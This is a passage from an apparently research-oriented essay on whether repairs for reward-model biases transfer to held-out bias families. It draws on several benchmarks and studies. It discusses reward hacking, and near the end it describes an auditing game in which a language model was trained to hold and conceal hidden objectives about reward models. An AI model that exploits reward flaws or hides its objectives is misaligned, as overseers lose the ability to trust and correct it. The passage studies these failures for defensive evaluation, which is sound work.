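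Testing on only a few families also makes it more likely that an ineffective repair will appear to work by chance. If a repair did nothing and each family was equally likely to show a gain or a loss, six families would all show a gain in one test out of 64. With only two families, both would show a gain in one test out of four.

### What four benchmarks can stand in for

None of the four main benchmarks for this purpose comes with a full leave-one-family-out test, but each provides some of the material for one.

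The Crome researchers tested on *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), which alters RewardBench examples in 28 ways. Some alterations follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate natural noise, such as speech recognition errors, or apply only to code, mathematics or safety. Most alterations change both responses in the same way, so the better response should still score higher. The benchmark can therefore test robustness to accidental variation in wording, but it is a poorer test of robustness to exploits, which give only the worse response an advantage.

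*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on right and wrong answers, most of them written by GPT-4o. Each answer has a short version, a long plain version and a long version with Markdown formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard" accuracy comes from the three in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and "easy" accuracy from the three in which the right answer does. A reward model that favours long, formatted answers does badly on the hard comparisons, and one that penalizes them does badly on the easy ones. Comparing the two scores can therefore reveal an overcorrection, but the benchmark covers only length and Markdown, which developers already know about.

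JudgeBiasBench has the widest choice of bias types, with 12, nine of which apply to a reward model that scores each response separately. For seven of these, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites a human-labelled pair, removing a feature such as false authority from the better response and adding it to the worse one. For gender and race, a statement such as "I am a woman" goes in front of the better response. A stronger Gemini model then discards pairs in which the change may have altered which response is better. Two annotators checked 100 rewritten pairs and found that 95% contained the intended feature and that in 97% the better response was still better.

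In all seven rewritten types, the worse response has the added feature, so a reward model can do well on them by penalizing the feature everywhere. Something like this may have happened in the repair that Zhou and colleagues tested, where their Llama reward model got 77.2% of the original pairs right and 83.7% of the biased ones. If it had only learned to ignore the added features, it should have done about equally well on both, unless the rewriting also widened the gap in quality between the responses. Test pairs in which the better response has the feature would help settle this.

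RewardHackBench concerns flaws of substance. Liu and colleagues had two attorneys draft or revise questions and good answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then gave each answer one flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers are on average only 1% longer than the good ones, so length is little help in telling them apart. These 784 pairs cover eight subcategories. Another 419 pairs, on general subjects, come from an older benchmark and contain answers to the wrong question or polished answers with a hidden flaw. Liu and colleagues reserve all 419 for testing, so two of the benchmark's five categories are already held out.

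### How a held-out family leaks into training

Suppose GPT-4o adds jargon to the rejected answers in the training data and false authority to the worse answers in the test. The reward model could learn to penalize phrasing typical of GPT-4o's rewrites. It would then do better on the held-out kind of bias without learning anything about biases in general.

Reward models do learn to recognize who wrote a text. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two human preference datasets. Every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from the other 5. They could therefore compare the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice with and without training on that pair:

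$$\text{memorization} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair left out}\big]$$

Then they looked for features of the pairs that predicted these probabilities, and found some that don't make an answer better. In the PRISM dataset, whose answers come from 21 language models, one of the strongest predictors was which model had written each answer. The reward models favoured answers from certain language models, mostly the ones that people favoured too. When a person had preferred an answer from a less favoured model, the reward models did much worse unless they had trained on that pair. In the other dataset, the reward models appeared to memorize the choices of a group of users who came almost entirely from a second round of recruitment.

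On pairs they had not trained on, the reward models also relied on simple rules, such as favouring the longer or more compliant answer. They learned exceptions largely by memorizing them. In a search-and-retrain loop, a reward model could likewise memorize the exploits in its training data and keep the rule that made them work. Verhoeven and colleagues caution that their results show associations, not proven causes. The estimates are also noisy because each pair was left out only five times.

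They recommend tests that hold out particular groups of users or particular response models. With edited pairs, the developer should also hold out the editing model. Ideally, the test would include trained and held-out families, each edited both by the model that made the training edits and by a new one. If the gain on the held-out family disappears with the new editor, the reward model had probably learned the original editor's style. Zhou and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because GPT-4o wrote their training edits and Gemini wrote the test edits. Quan and colleagues' collection combines 92,761 examples from eleven public datasets and records the source of each, so researchers who train detectors of reward hacking can use it to hold out whole sources.

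Families can also overlap. If the training data contain padding and the held-out family is verbosity, the test mostly measures whether the reward model recognizes a fault it was trained on. Less obviously, false citations, flattery and statements of confidence can overlap with verbosity too, because they all make an answer longer. Zhou and colleagues excluded pairs from JudgeBiasBench in which one answer was more than twice as long as the other, but they did so before the rewriting, which could change the lengths again. A developer can measure how each kind of edit changes length, formatting and tone, then merge the families whose edits have similar effects.

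The third leak occurs when a developer adjusts a method after looking at results on the held-out family. The developer has then used that family for training, even if no pair from it enters the data. For example, Liu and colleagues chose the strength of HARVE, the repair they tested on RewardHackBench, partly by its effect on RM-Bench, so its good RM-Bench score is not an independent result. They also report only the hard comparisons, so a new penalty on elaborate answers would count as an improvement.

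A popular benchmark can affect reward models in unintended ways. Wu and colleagues noticed that in all of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the right response puts the final answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. To keep a held-out test from affecting the model in this way, someone outside the project could choose the held-out family of biases and run the test once, after the developer has fixed every setting.

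### How much has transferred so far

RewardHackBench gives the closest approximation to a held-out-family test on reward models. HARVE retrains nothing. It changes only the vector that turns the reward model's internal state into a score, removing the directions associated with three or four kinds of flaw on which that reward model does worst. Averaging the published results for eight reward models gives these accuracies in percent:

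| Test pairs | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted subcategories | 62.3 | 86.2 | +24.0 |
| All other subcategories | 79.9 | 80.9 | +1.0 |
| Of these, answers to the wrong question | 66.8 | 72.5 | +5.7 |
| Of these, polished answers with a flaw | 79.8 | 78.7 | −1.1 |

Only 4% of the gain carried over to the other subcategories as a whole. The paper's text reports an improvement there for all eight reward models, but its table shows a decline for three. HARVE removed 64% of the errors in the targeted subcategories and 5% of those in the rest, so the difference isn't explained by the other subcategories having less room to improve. For answers to the wrong question, nearly all the improvement came from three of the eight reward models.

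The two held-out categories also differ from the targeted ones in subject and in how they were written, so the weak transfer could reflect the move from legal to general questions as well as the new kinds of flaw. With only two such categories, the spread between them gives hardly any idea of what would happen with a third.

JudgeBiasBench allows a rougher comparison. Zhou and colleagues used the same loss to train one reward model on ordinary pairs, one on extra pairs built around the benchmark's own types of bias, and one on OffsetBias, whose pairs were not designed around those types. The biases reversed 33.3% of the first model's correct judgements, 14.4% of the second's and 29.6% of the third's, so OffsetBias brought about a fifth of the improvement that the targeted pairs did. This isn't a clean test of transfer, since OffsetBias also covers some superficial qualities and the datasets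 differ in other ways, but the gap is similar in size to the one in the invented example above.

Training a model to be consistent gives better results. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) studied language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The method trains a model to respond to a prompt containing a biasing cue as it would without the cue, and it needs no correct answers. The researchers built tests for nine forms of biased reasoning, trained on one, and found that biased reasoning fell by an average of 37% on the other eight. They suggest that the method may help against biases nobody knows about yet. But training on a bias requires a version of the prompt without it, and for some biases there isn't one. For example, a multiple-choice question always has its options in some order.

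Wu and colleagues later applied a similar idea to reward models, training one to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. They then tested it on all 28 alterations, most of which it had never met in training. These are the accuracies in percent:

| RewardBench category | Ordinary model, original texts | Ordinary model, altered texts | Consistent model, original texts | Consistent model, altered texts |
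|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The drop in accuracy from original to altered texts shrank in every category, and it also shrank when Wu and colleagues left paraphrases out of the calculation. But part of the change came from lower accuracy on the originals. On difficult chat questions, the drop shrank by about 8 points, half because accuracy on altered texts rose and half because accuracy on the originals fell. On safety, the consistent model was less accurate on both. Another alteration, translating a text into Spanish and back, also produces a kind of paraphrase, so the families overlap somewhat. Still, accuracy on altered texts improved in three of the four categories, which is evidence of transfer between kinds of harmless change,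 though not necessarily to features that make a bad answer look good.

### Biases that resist a simple correction

The result of a leave-one-family-out test also depends on which families the developer includes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried the same simple correction on several biases in five reward models. They averaged a reward model's internal states over texts with a feature, such as hedged answers, and over matching texts without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$. They then removed that direction from the internal state $h$ before the reward model computed its score:

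$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\, p$$

This reduced biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list, though not equally in every reward model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point. The correction for length also worked on new kinds of prompts. Fein and colleagues derived it from school mathematics problems, and on RewardBench 2 it cut the rank correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for an older reward model that favoured long answers. However, this shows transfer between sets of prompts within a single family of bias, and each direction still comes from pairs that show a bias somebody has named.

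To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model got right when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favored that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The reward models also gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that was typical of particular language models. Fein and colleagues consider this bias too closely tied to content for a simple correction to work.

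A developer who holds out only bias families such as length and hedging may therefore overestimate transfer to a bias like sycophancy. At least one held-out family should be a feature that is good on some prompts and bad on others.

The direction of a bias can also differ between reward models. Several of the newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested penalized long answers, and even chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Training such a model on pairs with padded rejected responses could strengthen its bias against length, while the same data would help the older model. A transfer rate measured on one reward model is therefore a poor guide to another, so the test needs several reward models as well as several families of bias.

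### Planting biases for the test

Somebody thought of every bias family in these benchmarks, and most are familiar, but planted biases can be much stranger. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes an auditing game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), in which researchers tried to discover what a language model had secretly learned to pursue. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One belief was that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and another was that they penalize a particular feature of the programming language Kotlin.

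These biases are only a language model's beliefs about reward models, but a developer could train them into a real one. If the developer relabels recipe pairs so that the version with chocolate wins 80% of the time, a reward model that can detect only the chocolate will learn a bonus of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The repair team could then receive data on half of the planted biases and be tested on the rest, in both directions. Having many biases would also reduce the uncertainty. If gains varied as much as in the invented table, 52 independent families would narrow the interval around an average gain of 4 points to roughly 2 to 6.

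But the 52 beliefs aren't independent. *Diff Mining* looks for hidden training by comparing word probabilities before and after it. "AI" was among the words that stood out, because all the beliefs concern AI reward models. A repair team that noticed a common pattern among planted biases could also catch many at once. So the developer would have to vary both the subject and the form of the biases, and include more than the familiar kinds that Wang and colleagues planted to test their search.

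Arbitrary rules are also easier to separate from quality than a natural bias such as length, because whether a recipe includes chocolate has no connection with whether its instructions are correct. A harder test would plant a preference for praise only where the user's work is flawed. A repair would then have to remove the credit for undeserved praise without changing how the model scores anything else. Even if the repair succeeded, the result would apply only to the fixed set of responses in the test, the *audit distribution*, and a policy trained against the reward model could still write responses outside that set.
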